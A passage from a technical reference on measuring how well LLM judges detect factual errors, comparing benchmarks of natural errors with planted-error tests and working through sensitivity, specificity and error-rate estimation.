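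Other formats record these errors less clearly. Highlighting names would mark "Amazon" but not "record". Marking the claim "the police ordered Amazon to cease operations" as false doesn't show whether the company, the police or the order is wrong. When people highlight the faulty words, they can disagree about where the error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov compared 6,280 pairs of differing highlights of the same texts, and in 22% of the pairs one person's highlights lay inside the other's.

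Descriptions also show when a judge flags a text for the wrong reason. A judge that flagged only the length of the police investigation, which the summary gives correctly, would get full credit under a yes-or-no label but none under descriptions.

The drawback is that someone has to match the judge's descriptions with the human ones. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues had GPT-4o do this, its matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 compared with those made by people, so a judge's measured sensitivity will be slightly off even if the human descriptions are perfect. Writing good descriptions also takes skill. The benchmark's source dataset already had written explanations, but only a quarter were usable unchanged, and 27% needed difficult corrections by experts.

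It helps to record a description of each error as well as its type. Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted the missed errors into four categories only after the labelling was finished. Similarly, a developer who keeps a one-sentence description of every error can sort them again when a new model makes an unexpected kind of error.

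## How judges score on naturally occurring errors

Few developers have the resources to label hundreds of errors of each type, so many choose a judge by its score on a public benchmark. The benchmarks in this section consist mostly of natural errors, which models made while summarising documents or answering questions and which people then labelled.

### From single datasets to pooled benchmarks

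Researchers used to test each new detector on one or two datasets for a single task. In 2022, *TRUE* pooled 11 datasets and converted all their labels to a yes-or-no verdict on whether a text is consistent with its source. The conversion rules differed between datasets. In one, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top mark on a five-point scale, while in another, a majority of three labellers has to accept each sentence. Most of the errors also did not occur naturally. About 85% of the 105,000 examples come from fact-checking and paraphrase datasets, whose claims were written by people for the dataset or made by swapping words and translating sentences into another language and back.

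AggreFact followed in 2023 and contains only summaries, mainly from systems older than ChatGPT. In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett released LLM-AggreFact, which covers much more text by language models, including dialogue summaries, answers from AI search engines and the RAGTruth responses. It combines 11 datasets, and nearly every item is one sentence paired with a source document. Its public leaderboard ranks judges by balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets, so a dataset with 59 errors counts as much as one with several hundred.

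### Two judges with nearly the same score

Godbole and Jia ran five judges on the validation part of LLM-AggreFact, splitting RAGTruth into its four original parts to make 14 datasets. The two leading judges were Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a version of the fact-checking model MiniCheck, with an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo, with 76.2%. Their order reverses if the four parts of RAGTruth count separately in the average, with GPT-4 Turbo at 76.9% and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B at 76.7%.

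Godbole and Jia treat "supported" as the positive class, so their true negative rate is what this reference calls sensitivity. On average, GPT-4 Turbo has a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 88%, and Bespoke-MiniCheck has 69% and 84%, so both miss about a third of the labelled errors. Results vary widely between datasets. GPT-4 Turbo caught over 85% of the errors in a set of fact-checked ChatGPT answers, but only 17 of the 59 (29%, 95% interval 19–41%) in AggreFact-CNN, which contains news summaries.

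The two judges often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both judges flagged by the number that at least one flagged. This overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. It was lower on the datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims contained errors.

Some of that drop occurs simply because errors are rarer. Suppose two judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and err independently. On 1,000 claims with 500 errors, their flags overlap by 61%. On 1,000 claims with 20 errors, the overlap is 13%, because most flags are then false alarms and the two judges raise them on different claims. A developer who reads one judge's flags to learn how a model goes wrong will therefore reach conclusions that depend heavily on the judge, particularly if the model is accurate.

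Judges agree much more on short answers. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) used GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro to judge answers to trivia questions. All three gave the same verdict 97.7% of the time, though Gemini declined to label nearly 30% of the questions. A short trivia answer leaves little room for a subtle error, so this agreement is weak evidence about long responses.

Godbole and Jia also found that the judges rely on wording shared between the claim and the source. They measured what share of the two-word sequences in each claim also appears in the source. Among summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the errors in the claims with the most copied wording. The judges also raised more false alarms on correct claims that were worded differently from the source. A model that paraphrases well can therefore score worse than one that copies and makes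 small mistakes.

Long sources also cause problems for judges that can read only a few hundred words at a time. These judges compare the claim with each piece of the document separately and accept it if any one piece supports it, but no single piece supports a claim that combines facts from two distant passages. To measure the effect, Godbole and Jia forced Bespoke-MiniCheck to read in pieces of 500 tokens. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, its sensitivity rose from 87% to 91%, but its specificity fell from 84% to 63%.

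### Wrong error rates and false differences between models

A judge's score on a benchmark does not show whether the judge will overstate or understate a model's error rate. On TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a smaller judge called MiniCheck-RoBERTa both score about 69% balanced accuracy. Human labellers found errors in 19–20% of each system's claims, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6–13% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 30–36%. The gap is wider for whole summaries. For one system, the labellers found an error in 49% of the summaries, while GPT-4 Turbo flagged 19% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 79%.

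GPT-4 Turbo also found differences between these systems that the human labels don't support. It flagged 6.3% of one system's claims and 11–13% of every other system's, which would suggest that system makes about half as many errors as the others. Five of the 15 pairs of systems differed significantly by GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, but none did by the human labels.

Across eight datasets with at least six systems each, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of system pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck got 20% wrong. Godbole and Jia counted a pair as wrong if the judge's scores showed a significant difference where the labels showed none, or the reverse. Neither judge ranked a significantly better system below a worse one. On TofuEval-MediaSum, a judge that passed every claim would have had no wrong pairs, because the labels showed no significant differences between systems.

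The estimates go wrong partly because a judge's specificity depends on which model wrote the claims. In RAGTruth's answers to web searches, labellers found errors in 0.6% of GPT-4's claims and 3.6% of those by Llama-2-70B, an older open model. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 3.2% and 21.0% respectively, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 3% on GPT-4's claims and at least 18% on Llama's. Favouritism towards a related model can't be the main reason, because Bespoke-MiniCheck similarly flagged 4.3% and 26.2%. Llama's answers may contain more loosely supported statements, and some of the apparent false alarms may be errors that the labellers missed.

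With the judge's average sensitivity (73%) and specificity (83%) on this dataset, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an error rate of −24% for GPT-4.

Godbole and Jia tested this correction, which they call "adjusted counts", along with two ways of choosing the score at which Bespoke-MiniCheck flags a claim. They calibrated each method on one system and applied it to the other five, using each system in turn for calibration. The table gives the average absolute difference between the estimated and labelled error rates, in percentage points.

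| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Rogan–Gladen | Threshold that matches the labelled error rate | Threshold with the best balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent-news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web searches | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction made the estimates worse on three of the four parts. When the calibration used only GPT-3.5, the system with the fewest errors, the average distance on the CNN/DM summaries was 65.6 points. GPT-3.5 has at most ten labelled errors there, so the judge's sensitivity could barely be estimated. Godbole and Jia advise against calibrating on the most accurate system, but a developer whose own model is accurate may have no other system to use.

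Choosing the threshold that matches the labelled error rate did best on every part. At that threshold, missed errors and false alarms cancel out, but they stop cancelling when the error rate changes. Suppose a judge catches 60% of errors, and its threshold balances the two kinds of mistake for a model with a 10% error rate. On a model with a 2% error rate, the same judge will flag about 5.6% of claims.

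### FaithBench and the effect of choosing disputed cases

The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard of how often language models add unsupported statements to summaries. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from it, and to save labelling time they looked for summaries that were hard for automatic detectors to judge. They ran five detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, on ten models' summaries of each passage, and kept the passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing faulty passages, they had 66 passages and 660 summaries.

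All the detectors scored close to chance on this set. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, 57.7%. GPT-4o had 56.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 44.9%, which is worse than guessing.

The selection would produce scores like these even if the detectors were good. When two judges disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree about every summary in a set, their balanced accuracies add up to 100%, so they average 50% however accurate they are elsewhere. For example, two independent judges with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 will disagree on about 6 of 20 errors and 93 of 980 correct claims. Each judge has a balanced accuracy of 87.5% on all 1,000 claims, but only 50% on the 99 where they disagree.

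A third judge of the same quality, independent of the other two, would score 87.5% on the 99 disputed claims. A benchmark of disputed cases is therefore unfair to the judges used to select them, and a new judge can beat those judges just by making different errors. This can't fully explain the low scores on FaithBench, because three versions of MiniCheck weren't used to select its cases and still scored only 50–55%. Either the cases are hard for judges in general, or MiniCheck shares weaknesses with the detectors used to select them.

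Bao and colleagues warn that their FaithBench results hold only for challenging samples. Selecting for these samples removes most of the errors that every detector catches, which makes a judge's sensitivity look too low, and most of the errors that every detector misses, which makes sensitivity look too high. Nobody knows how many errors of either kind there were, so FaithBench can't show what share of errors a judge would catch in ordinary summaries.

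When Tamber and colleagues later ran the same judges on several benchmarks, the scores depended heavily on the choice of cases. With one prompt, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries, 81.6% on a set of meeting summaries, 80.4% on a subset of AggreFact and 62.5% on FaithBench.

### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues' o3-mini results in the previous section came from FaithJudge, a method that first gives the judge other models' labelled summaries of the same article. On FaithBench's clear cases, o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with FaithJudge, compared with 68.8% with the better of two ordinary whole-summary prompts.

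The next table compares o3-mini with an ordinary prompt and with FaithJudge on the sets Vectara uses for its newer leaderboard. The FaithBench figures are lower here because ambiguous and harmless additions also count as errors.

| Set | Ordinary prompt | FaithJudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth answers | 81.6% | 85.4% |
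| RAGTruth business descriptions | 75.1% | 85.1% |

As the number of examples grew, sensitivity rose clearly and specificity fell slightly. The examples probably help by showing the judge how strict the labellers were and pointing to the places in an article where models tend to make mistakes. For example, if three other models confused the same two people, the judge only has to check whether the new summary does too.

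The second kind of help is available only when people have already labelled several responses to the same source. That suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarises the same articles, but not a developer monitoring ordinary use, where almost every source is new. Examples from other sources seem to help much less. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three examples that it had previously got wrong, its F1 rose from 0.617 to 0.628 on RAGTruth's answers and fell from 0.694 to 0.692 on their own benchmark. They used a different judge and fewer examples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

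FaithJudge may also raise more false alarms in ordinary use than these scores suggest. Tamber and colleagues dropped every RAGTruth source for which no model's response had a labelled error. With an accurate model, most sources would have no errors in their responses, and the judge's specificity on such sources is unknown. Reading several marked errors first may also make the judge more likely to flag another.

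FaithJudge seems better at ranking models than at measuring their error rates. For the ten models in FaithBench, it ordered six of the 45 pairs differently from the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's older detector. But when three different language models served as the judge, they found errors in 6%, 10% and 14% of the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Trivia+

Most benchmarks pair each response with a fairly short source. Chen and colleagues built Trivia+ to include long ones, up to 94,000 characters. Of its 3,224 answers by three models, 1,123 (35%) contain an error. For a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, and two more joined if the first two disagreed. If there was still no clear majority, another two joined, so a sentence could have up to six labels. The remaining answers have three labels each. Agreement was only 0.46 (Fleiss's kappa) on items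 with three independent labels.

Chen and colleagues enriched Trivia+ for errors by keeping only questions for which one model's answer shared almost no wording with the known correct answer, since such answers are more likely to be wrong. They checked whether this had made the errors easier to find, and detectors did about equally well at different levels of shared wording. However, all the answers they compared were below the cut-off for shared wording, so the check doesn't cover wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

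Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain prompt had the highest F1 of the judges. Its published scores imply that, on the 645 test answers, it caught 184 of 224 errors (82%, 95% interval 77–87%) and passed 299 of 421 correct answers (71%). At a 2% error rate, a judge with these rates would raise about 17 false alarms for every real error it caught.

Chen and colleagues report that every detector did worse on long sources. Claude's F1 was 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters and 0.62 on those over 5,000. But the error rate was also lower for long sources, 28% compared with 40%, and F1 falls with the error rate. If Claude's sensitivity and specificity were the same at both lengths, its F1 would still be expected to fall from about 0.73 to 0.64, so its scores are not evidence that it judges long sources less accurately. Another method, which has Claude compare several answers to the same question, dropped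 from 0.74 to 0.51, and the lower error rate explains only about a third of that drop.

The test set is also too small to compare types of error. Claude caught 83% of the errors that contradict the source and 74% of those that add information the source doesn't mention. The difference wasn't significant, but only 27 errors were of the second type, and the interval for the 74% runs from 55% to 87%.

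### Newer judges

Most of the judges above date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models score higher, but their scores mostly measure overall agreement with human labels. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with about 91% of human labels of factual consistency, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.79. Qwen3.6-Plus had a kappa of 0.88. DocScope describes the task as largely saturated for frontier judges. The human labellers had a majority agreement rate of 92%, so a judge at 91% may be about as reliable as one person.

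These kappas would be much lower on ordinary output, where errors are rarer. GPT-5.4's accuracy and kappa imply that about 27% of the items belong to the rarer class. If those items are the errors, and the judge makes as many misses as false alarms, its sensitivity is about 83% and its specificity about 94%. At a 2% error rate, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.32, and four in five of its flags would be false alarms.

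*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges on two older sets of news summaries. On the larger set, SummEval, GPT-5 Mini agreed with 88.7% of the labels and Gemini with 86.9%. A judge that passed every summary would have agreed with 81.6%. Two of the researchers then rechecked disputed labels after reading the models' explanations, and often sided with the models. Both judges agreed with about 91% of the revised labels. On the smaller set, the revision widened Gemini's lead from under two points to six. Labeling errors can therefore change a judge's score by more than the difference between two good judges.

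Labels can also favour particular judges. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) ran eight judges on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited source. Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had helped to produce the labels, which probably raised their scores. No judge was best at deciding both whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The main score was F1 with "pass" as the positive class, which doesn't show how many unsupported claims a judge catches.

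Very high scores sometimes depend on a few errors. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) had an area under the ROC curve of 0.755 on the harder of two sets taken from LLM-AggreFact, and 0.976 on a multi-turn version of RAGTruth that has only 12 errors. If one of those 12 had ranked in the middle of the list instead of at the top, the area would have dropped by about 0.04. The detector's F1 on the RAGTruth set was 0.52 at the standard threshold.

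### How many errors stand behind each score

The number of labelled errors in a benchmark limits how small a difference in sensitivity between judges it can detect. The next table gives the difference that has an 80% chance of reaching significance. It uses the sample-size formula for two judges tested on the same errors and assumes that they disagree on 20% of them. Several error counts are calculated from published percentages.

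| Set | Labelled errors | Detectable difference | Errors per system | Detectable difference on one system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 59 | 16 points | 2, 3, 12 and 42 | 19 points on one system, none on the others |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 354 | 7 points | 50–76 | 14–17 points |
| RAGTruth, CNN/DM summaries | 187 | 9 points | at most 10 each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | none on those two |
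| SummEval | 294 | 7 points | 18 on average | none on a typical system |
| FaithBench, unwanted errors | 344 | 7 points | 24–45 | 18 points at best |
| Trivia+, test set | 224 | 8 points | about 37, 44 and 143 | 10–20 points |

"None" means that the judges would probably disagree on fewer than six errors, the minimum for McNemar's test. If they disagree on 20% of errors, a set must contain 30 errors to produce six disagreements on average. The table is also somewhat optimistic, because most of these sets include several models' responses to the same source, and errors about one source tend to be alike. FaithBench's 344 errors, for example, come from fewer than 70 passages.

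The differences between leading judges are often too small to detect with any of these sets. On the CNN/DM summaries in RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo caught 121 of the 187 errors and Bespoke-MiniCheck caught 118. Detecting a true difference of five percentage points in the share of errors caught would take about 625 errors.

Pooling the datasets in LLM-AggreFact gives more errors, but most come from error-prone models. In the CNN/DM summaries, at most 20 of the 187 errors come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the rest come from Llama-2 and Mistral models. A judge's score on these summaries therefore mainly reflects how well it catches the mistakes of weak models. Labellers found errors in 0.8% of the claims by GPT-3.5, which was already an old model in 2024. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within ten points takes 62 errors, which would require labelling about 7,750 GPT-3.5 claims.

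## What tests with planted errors can show

Labelling 7,750 claims to find 62 errors is rarely practical, but one person can write 62 errors in a day or two. In a planted-error test, an experimenter takes a correct text, changes one detail to make it wrong, and checks whether the judge flags it. The experimenter can produce as many errors of each type as the test needs. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends planted errors by arguing that developers rarely have enough natural ones to test with, though it concedes that natural errors are more valuable.

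The judge also has to read the original texts, because a judge that flags both versions may not have detected the change. Youden's J is the share of altered texts the judge flags minus the share of originals it flags. A judge that flags 95% of altered texts and 60% of originals flags more altered texts than the example judge, but its J is only 0.35 instead of 0.75.

### Early tests on summaries and answers

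In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) planted one, two or three errors in human-written summaries and checked whether ten automatic scores fell as the errors accumulated. Most did, but ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, two common measures of word overlap, sometimes rose. Swapping "increased" for "decreased", for example, reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves nearly all of its words in place.

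Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, decided how to alter claims by studying 140 mistakes made by the detector FactCC. They wrote rules that swap in antonyms, change numbers, replace names or cut details, and tested six detectors on the 24 resulting sets. Some of the changes keep the claim true, so the sets also test for false alarms. Chen and colleagues left out errors that depend on background knowledge, which they considered too hard for the detectors, so the sets can't show how often a detector misses such errors.

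In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers make the smallest edit to a news summary that would introduce one error, producing 889 pairs that cover seven types of error. BARTScore gave the altered summary a lower score than the original in 92% of the pairs with a prescribed error type, the best result of the 12 detectors. But its area under the ROC curve was only 0.60, while QAFactEval, which ordered 84% of the pairs correctly, reached 0.72. BARTScore's scores probably vary more between articles than between the right and wrong versions of one summary. The area under the curve is more relevant to ordinary use, where a judge has no correct version to compare with.

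*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on long answers instead of summaries. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the answers and altered them, and students checked the alterations. Of the 2,400 altered answers, 483 contain a factual change and 516 are harmless rewrites. The rest test writing, reasoning and following instructions. On average, the judges missed the drop in quality in over half the cases.

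The harmless rewrites change the interpretation of these results. When GPT-4 Turbo gave a score with an explanation, the score changed after 46% of the factual alterations and 29% of the harmless rewrites. With a scoring rubric, the figures were 27% and 4%. The rubric made GPT-4 Turbo look much less sensitive, but it widened the gap between real errors and harmless changes from 17 to 23 percentage points. Llama-3-70B, which received the correct answer for comparison, missed only 1% of the factual errors, but it also gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites, so it was marking down nearly everything.

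Ramprasad and Wallace (2025) found in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* that some automatic scores react more to harmless edits than to factual corrections. In a planted-error test without harmless edits, such a score would appear to detect errors when it was only reacting to changes in the text.

### Graded errors in *Can We Trust the Judges?*

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, extended a 2025 study that asked whether judges can tell slightly wrong answers from very wrong ones. Their program makes five versions of each correct answer:

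1. A language model paraphrases the answer, which gives version A0.
2. A grammar parser marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates and quantities. It skips grammatical subjects and any phrase that shares a content word with the question.
3. A language model ranks the phrases by importance, and the program keeps the top 80%.
4. The program divides these phrases into four groups, each with a mix of more and less important ones.
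5. A language model replaces one group with plausible but wrong alternatives, which gives A1. It then alters a second group in A1 to make A2, and continues in the same way to A4.

In an answer about US Independence Day, A1 changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5. A2 also changes the year to 1781, A3 describes the federal holiday as "an unofficial event", and A4 has the colonies gaining independence from Spain. A1 still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and places the vote for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", so a judge could flag the contradictions without knowing any history. But a model that gets a date wrong in ordinary writing may well make the surrounding sentences consistent with the error.

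To check the quality of the planted errors, Gharsallah and colleagues had a human expert write the same five versions for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the expert's and the program's versions side by side without knowing which was which. For each pair, they picked the version that better matched the intended level, or rated both as good or both as bad. Nearly all the A0 pairs were ties, so the researchers kept only the other 80 pairs.

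By the published counts, the verdicts favoured the program in 27 pairs, the expert in 17, and neither in 36. Scoring these as +1, −1 and 0 gives an average of 0.125. The researchers had decided in advance to call the program no worse than the expert if the lower confidence limit was above −0.1, and it was 0.025. Gatti Pinheiro, one of the researchers, concludes in a blog post about the project, *Can We Trust the Judges?*, that the program "performs on par with experts".

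The 80 pairs are weaker evidence than 80 independent pairs would be, because they come from only 20 questions, with four versions of each, and each version builds on the one before. If verdicts on the same question had a correlation of 0.7, a one-sided 95% limit would fall to about −0.11, just below the researchers' margin. The evaluators also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.11). Random verdicts make any two sources look equal, so this noise favours a finding of parity. The evaluators judged only whether each version fitted its level. To find out whether the program's errors are as hard to detect as the expert's, the researchers would have to run the automatic judges on both.

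The main experiment used 100 questions, which gave 500 answers. Six open-weight models scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the correct one. Two other methods split each answer into claims and calculated a score from the verdict on each claim. One was the RAGAS software with GPT-4o-mini, and the other combined an open model with a small classifier. The next table shows the correlation between the scores and the level of error, where −1 is perfect. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures whether the order is right.

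| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six models scoring whole answers | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Open model and small classifier | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |

The choice of model doesn't explain all of the difference. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.74 when it scored whole answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims for the classifier.

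However, the test suits methods that count claims. Each level changes roughly another fifth of the facts, and RAGAS's average score fell from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts left unchanged at A4. A judge that gives the lowest mark to any answer with a serious error would have a weaker correlation, even if it detected every error. The step from A0 to A1 is the most relevant to validation with rare errors, but even A1 changes roughly a fifth of the facts, while a good current model might get only one claim in twenty wrong.

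### Tests of newer judges

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant errors in human-written peer reviews of AI papers, such as a wrong number or a complaint that the paper lacks an experiment it actually includes. The judge has to compare the review with the paper. GPT-5.2 flagged 89% of the reviews with planted errors but, judging from its accuracy and precision, also flagged about 73% of the unaltered ones. It did better on single sentences, catching 73% of the planted errors and flagging about 16% of the unaltered sentences.

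*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induces errors by giving models a context that contains a false value. Some answers adopt the false value and others avoid it. Judges from the GPT, Grok and Gemini families flagged 84.6% of the answers that adopted it. They also raised 209 apparent false alarms, but 176 of these were on answers that pointed out a conflict or declined to answer. An answer that mentions the false value to question it doesn't clearly belong to either class, so some labels can be in doubt even when the errors are planted.

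A planted change can also fail to produce a real error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) plants errors in medical answers and uses GPT-5.6 Luna to check that each one is of the intended type, could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text grammatically. Clinicians then review the results. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) plants one error in each of 2,092 explanations in fields such as medicine and law. One type of error reverses a logical relationship, such as cause and effect, but leaves the wording nearly the same.

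Judges can also be right for the wrong reason. *RankJudge* (2026) plants a flaw, such as an evasive reply, in one of two conversations, so a judge that guesses would pick the right one half the time. In one example, 17 of 21 judges picked the right conversation, but only 13 also identified the turn with the flaw. A factuality test should likewise require the judge to point to the planted error, so that a flag on some other sentence doesn't count as a success.

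### Comparing planted and natural errors

Gabriel and colleagues tested the same automatic scores on 500 summaries with natural errors. On one-sentence news summaries, the correlation between the number of planted errors and the average value of BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was −1.00. With natural errors, the correlation was −0.17 for news summaries and +0.03 for dialogue summaries. Part of this gap arises because the planted correlation uses only three data points, the averages for one, two and three errors, so almost any score that falls steadily as errors are added will have a correlation close to −1. The natural correlation uses individual summaries, which vary much more. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that human-labelled data are still necessary.

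Ma and colleagues found that their planted errors were harder to detect than natural ones. Areas under the ROC curve were mostly between 0.50 and 0.70 on the planted errors, and between 0.70 and 0.84 on a set of natural errors from the same news collection. The ranking of detectors also changed. QuestEval did fairly well on planted errors but came last on natural ones. A summary with a planted error differs from its correct version by only a few words, so a detector can't rely on differences in style between good and bad summaries. The scores on natural errors may therefore overstate how well detectors recognize factual errors.

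The workers in that experiment also made different kinds of errors from the ones models make. Of the 196 edits for which workers could choose the type of error, only one gave a pronoun or other reference the wrong antecedent. Pagnoni and colleagues had found that such errors were among the most common in models' three-sentence news summaries.

In machine translation, *HalOmi* (2023) compared detectors on natural translations and on translations from a model that researchers had deliberately disturbed to produce more errors. It warns that conclusions from the disturbed model are unlikely to transfer. Belikova and Rykov caution more generally that artificial errors can carry traces of how they were made. A detector may learn to recognise those traces.

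Lin and colleagues made the most useful comparison for rare errors. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews without seeing any detector's output and found errors in 20 (1.7%). The table compares these results with those for planted errors. The shares of unaltered reviews that were flagged are calculated from published scores.

| Detector | Planted errors caught | Unaltered reviews flagged | Natural errors caught | Error-free reviews flagged |
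| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | about 80% | 20 of 20 | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | about 36% | 19 of 20 | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 85% | about 13% | 20 of 20 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 87% | about 11% | 16 of 20 | 23% |

Both trained detectors raised many more false alarms on real reviews than you would expect from the planted test. The trained Qwen3-32B raised about 13 for every natural error it caught. Lin and colleagues had planted errors only in reviews whose points matched the final assessment of the paper, to avoid reviews that were already unreliable, so the test reviews were cleaner than ordinary ones.

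GPT-OSS-120B instead fell from about 80% to 33%. Cleaner text can't explain that drop, so the two tests may have differed in their instructions or in some other way.

The untrained Qwen3-32B caught 61% of the planted errors and 19 of the 20 natural ones, so the natural errors seem to have been easier for it. But the 20 include only errors that the experts noticed, and nobody measured how many they missed. If the experts missed the subtle errors, the 20 they found would be easy for a detector too.

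The planted test would also have slightly favoured the smaller trained model, which was 88% accurate, compared with 86% for the larger one. The larger model caught four more natural errors, with about the same rate of false alarms. Four disagreements are too few to be significant, so the natural set doesn't show which model is better.

Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the planted test, caught 17 of the 20 natural errors and flagged only three of the 1,141 other reviews. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is 64% to 95%. Its low false-alarm rate is much more certain, and no set of planted errors could have measured it.

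### Combining planted errors with natural output

Developers can use planted errors to measure a judge's sensitivity to each type of error, and ordinary output to measure its specificity and the error rate. A planted set can't give the error rate because the experimenter chose how many errors to plant, and the judge's precision and F1 on that set depend on that choice.

Suppose a developer plants 62 errors of each of four types in the model's own responses, and labellers also check 1,860 claims chosen at random from ordinary output. If the judge's specificity is 95%, the random sample is large enough to measure it to within about one percentage point. At a 2% error rate, the sample also contains about 37 natural errors, which the developer can use to check whether the results on planted errors hold for natural ones. Finding 62 natural errors of each type would require labelling at least 12,400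 randomly chosen claims.

| Type of error | Planted errors caught | Natural errors in the sample | Expected number caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered details | 50 of 62 | 15 | 12.1 |
| False additions | 56 of 62 | 10 | 9.0 |
| Wrong connections | 37 of 62 | 6 | 3.6 |
| True but unsupported additions | 25 of 62 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Total | 168 of 248 | 37 | 27.1 |

If planted errors of each type are as hard to catch as natural ones, the judge should catch about 27 of the 37 natural errors, though chance could put the count anywhere from about 22 to 32. Catching only 18 would be strong evidence that the planted errors were too easy. Catching 24 wouldn't settle the question, because that result is consistent with the predicted sensitivity of 73% and with one ten points lower.

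When the results on planted and natural errors disagree, the developer should rely on the natural errors, despite the wide confidence interval, and read the ones that the judge missed. These may include a kind of error that nobody thought to plant. After planting more errors of that kind, the developer needs fresh natural errors for the next comparison, because the old ones influenced the choice of what to plant.

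Planting errors in responses from the model under test also helps, since a change of style could reveal them. More than one person or model should write the errors. Lin and colleagues found that a detector trained on errors from one language model did almost as well on errors from two others. But all three models had followed the same taxonomy and instructions, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector would do on other kinds of errors.

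Researchers outside factuality have used similar designs. *OptArgus* (2026) tests detectors of mistakes in mathematical optimisation models on correct examples, examples with one planted error, and 6,292 natural outputs. Natural outputs often contain several overlapping mistakes, so experts labelled each output as a whole without assigning fine-grained error types. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) pairs faulty runs of medical AI agents with correct ones. It reports missed errors separately for the most harmful level and also examines unmodified runs for natural errors.

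### Planting errors for the labellers

The part of this design that uses naturally occurring errors still depends on labellers, who miss many subtle errors. Planting errors among the claims they check gives an estimate of how many they miss.

In the earlier example, 1,000 claims contained 20 errors, of which the labellers found 13 and the judge caught 12. Suppose the developer mixes 62 planted errors into the same batch, and the labellers find 40, or 65%. Dividing the 13 natural errors they found by 0.65 gives an estimate of 20 in all. The interval for 40 out of 62 runs from 52% to 75%, so the estimate could be from about 17 to 25, and chance in the 13 adds further uncertainty.

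Running the judge on the same planted errors shows whether it misses the same ones as the labellers:

| | Labellers find it | Labellers miss it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge flags it | 33 | 4 | 37 |
| Judge passes it | 7 | 18 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 62 |

If the labellers' verdicts were the only reference, the judge's sensitivity would be 82%, because it caught 33 of the 40 planted errors that the labellers caught. Its real sensitivity to the planted errors is 60% (37 of 62). Both missed 18 errors, which the developer knows about only from having planted them. If the judge and the labellers had missed errors independently, both would have missed about nine.

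The developer can then correct the sensitivity estimated from natural errors. The judge caught about 10.6 of the 13 natural errors that the labellers found. If it also caught 4/22 of the estimated seven that they missed, its sensitivity would be about 11.9/20, or 60%.

These corrections work only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the natural ones. If they were easier and the labellers found 90% of them, the estimated number of natural errors would be only 14. One way to make planted errors more realistic is to take errors that models made naturally and labellers missed until a later review, and insert them into responses on the same subject. A set made only of such errors would be too hard, so the set should also include some that labellers found the first time.

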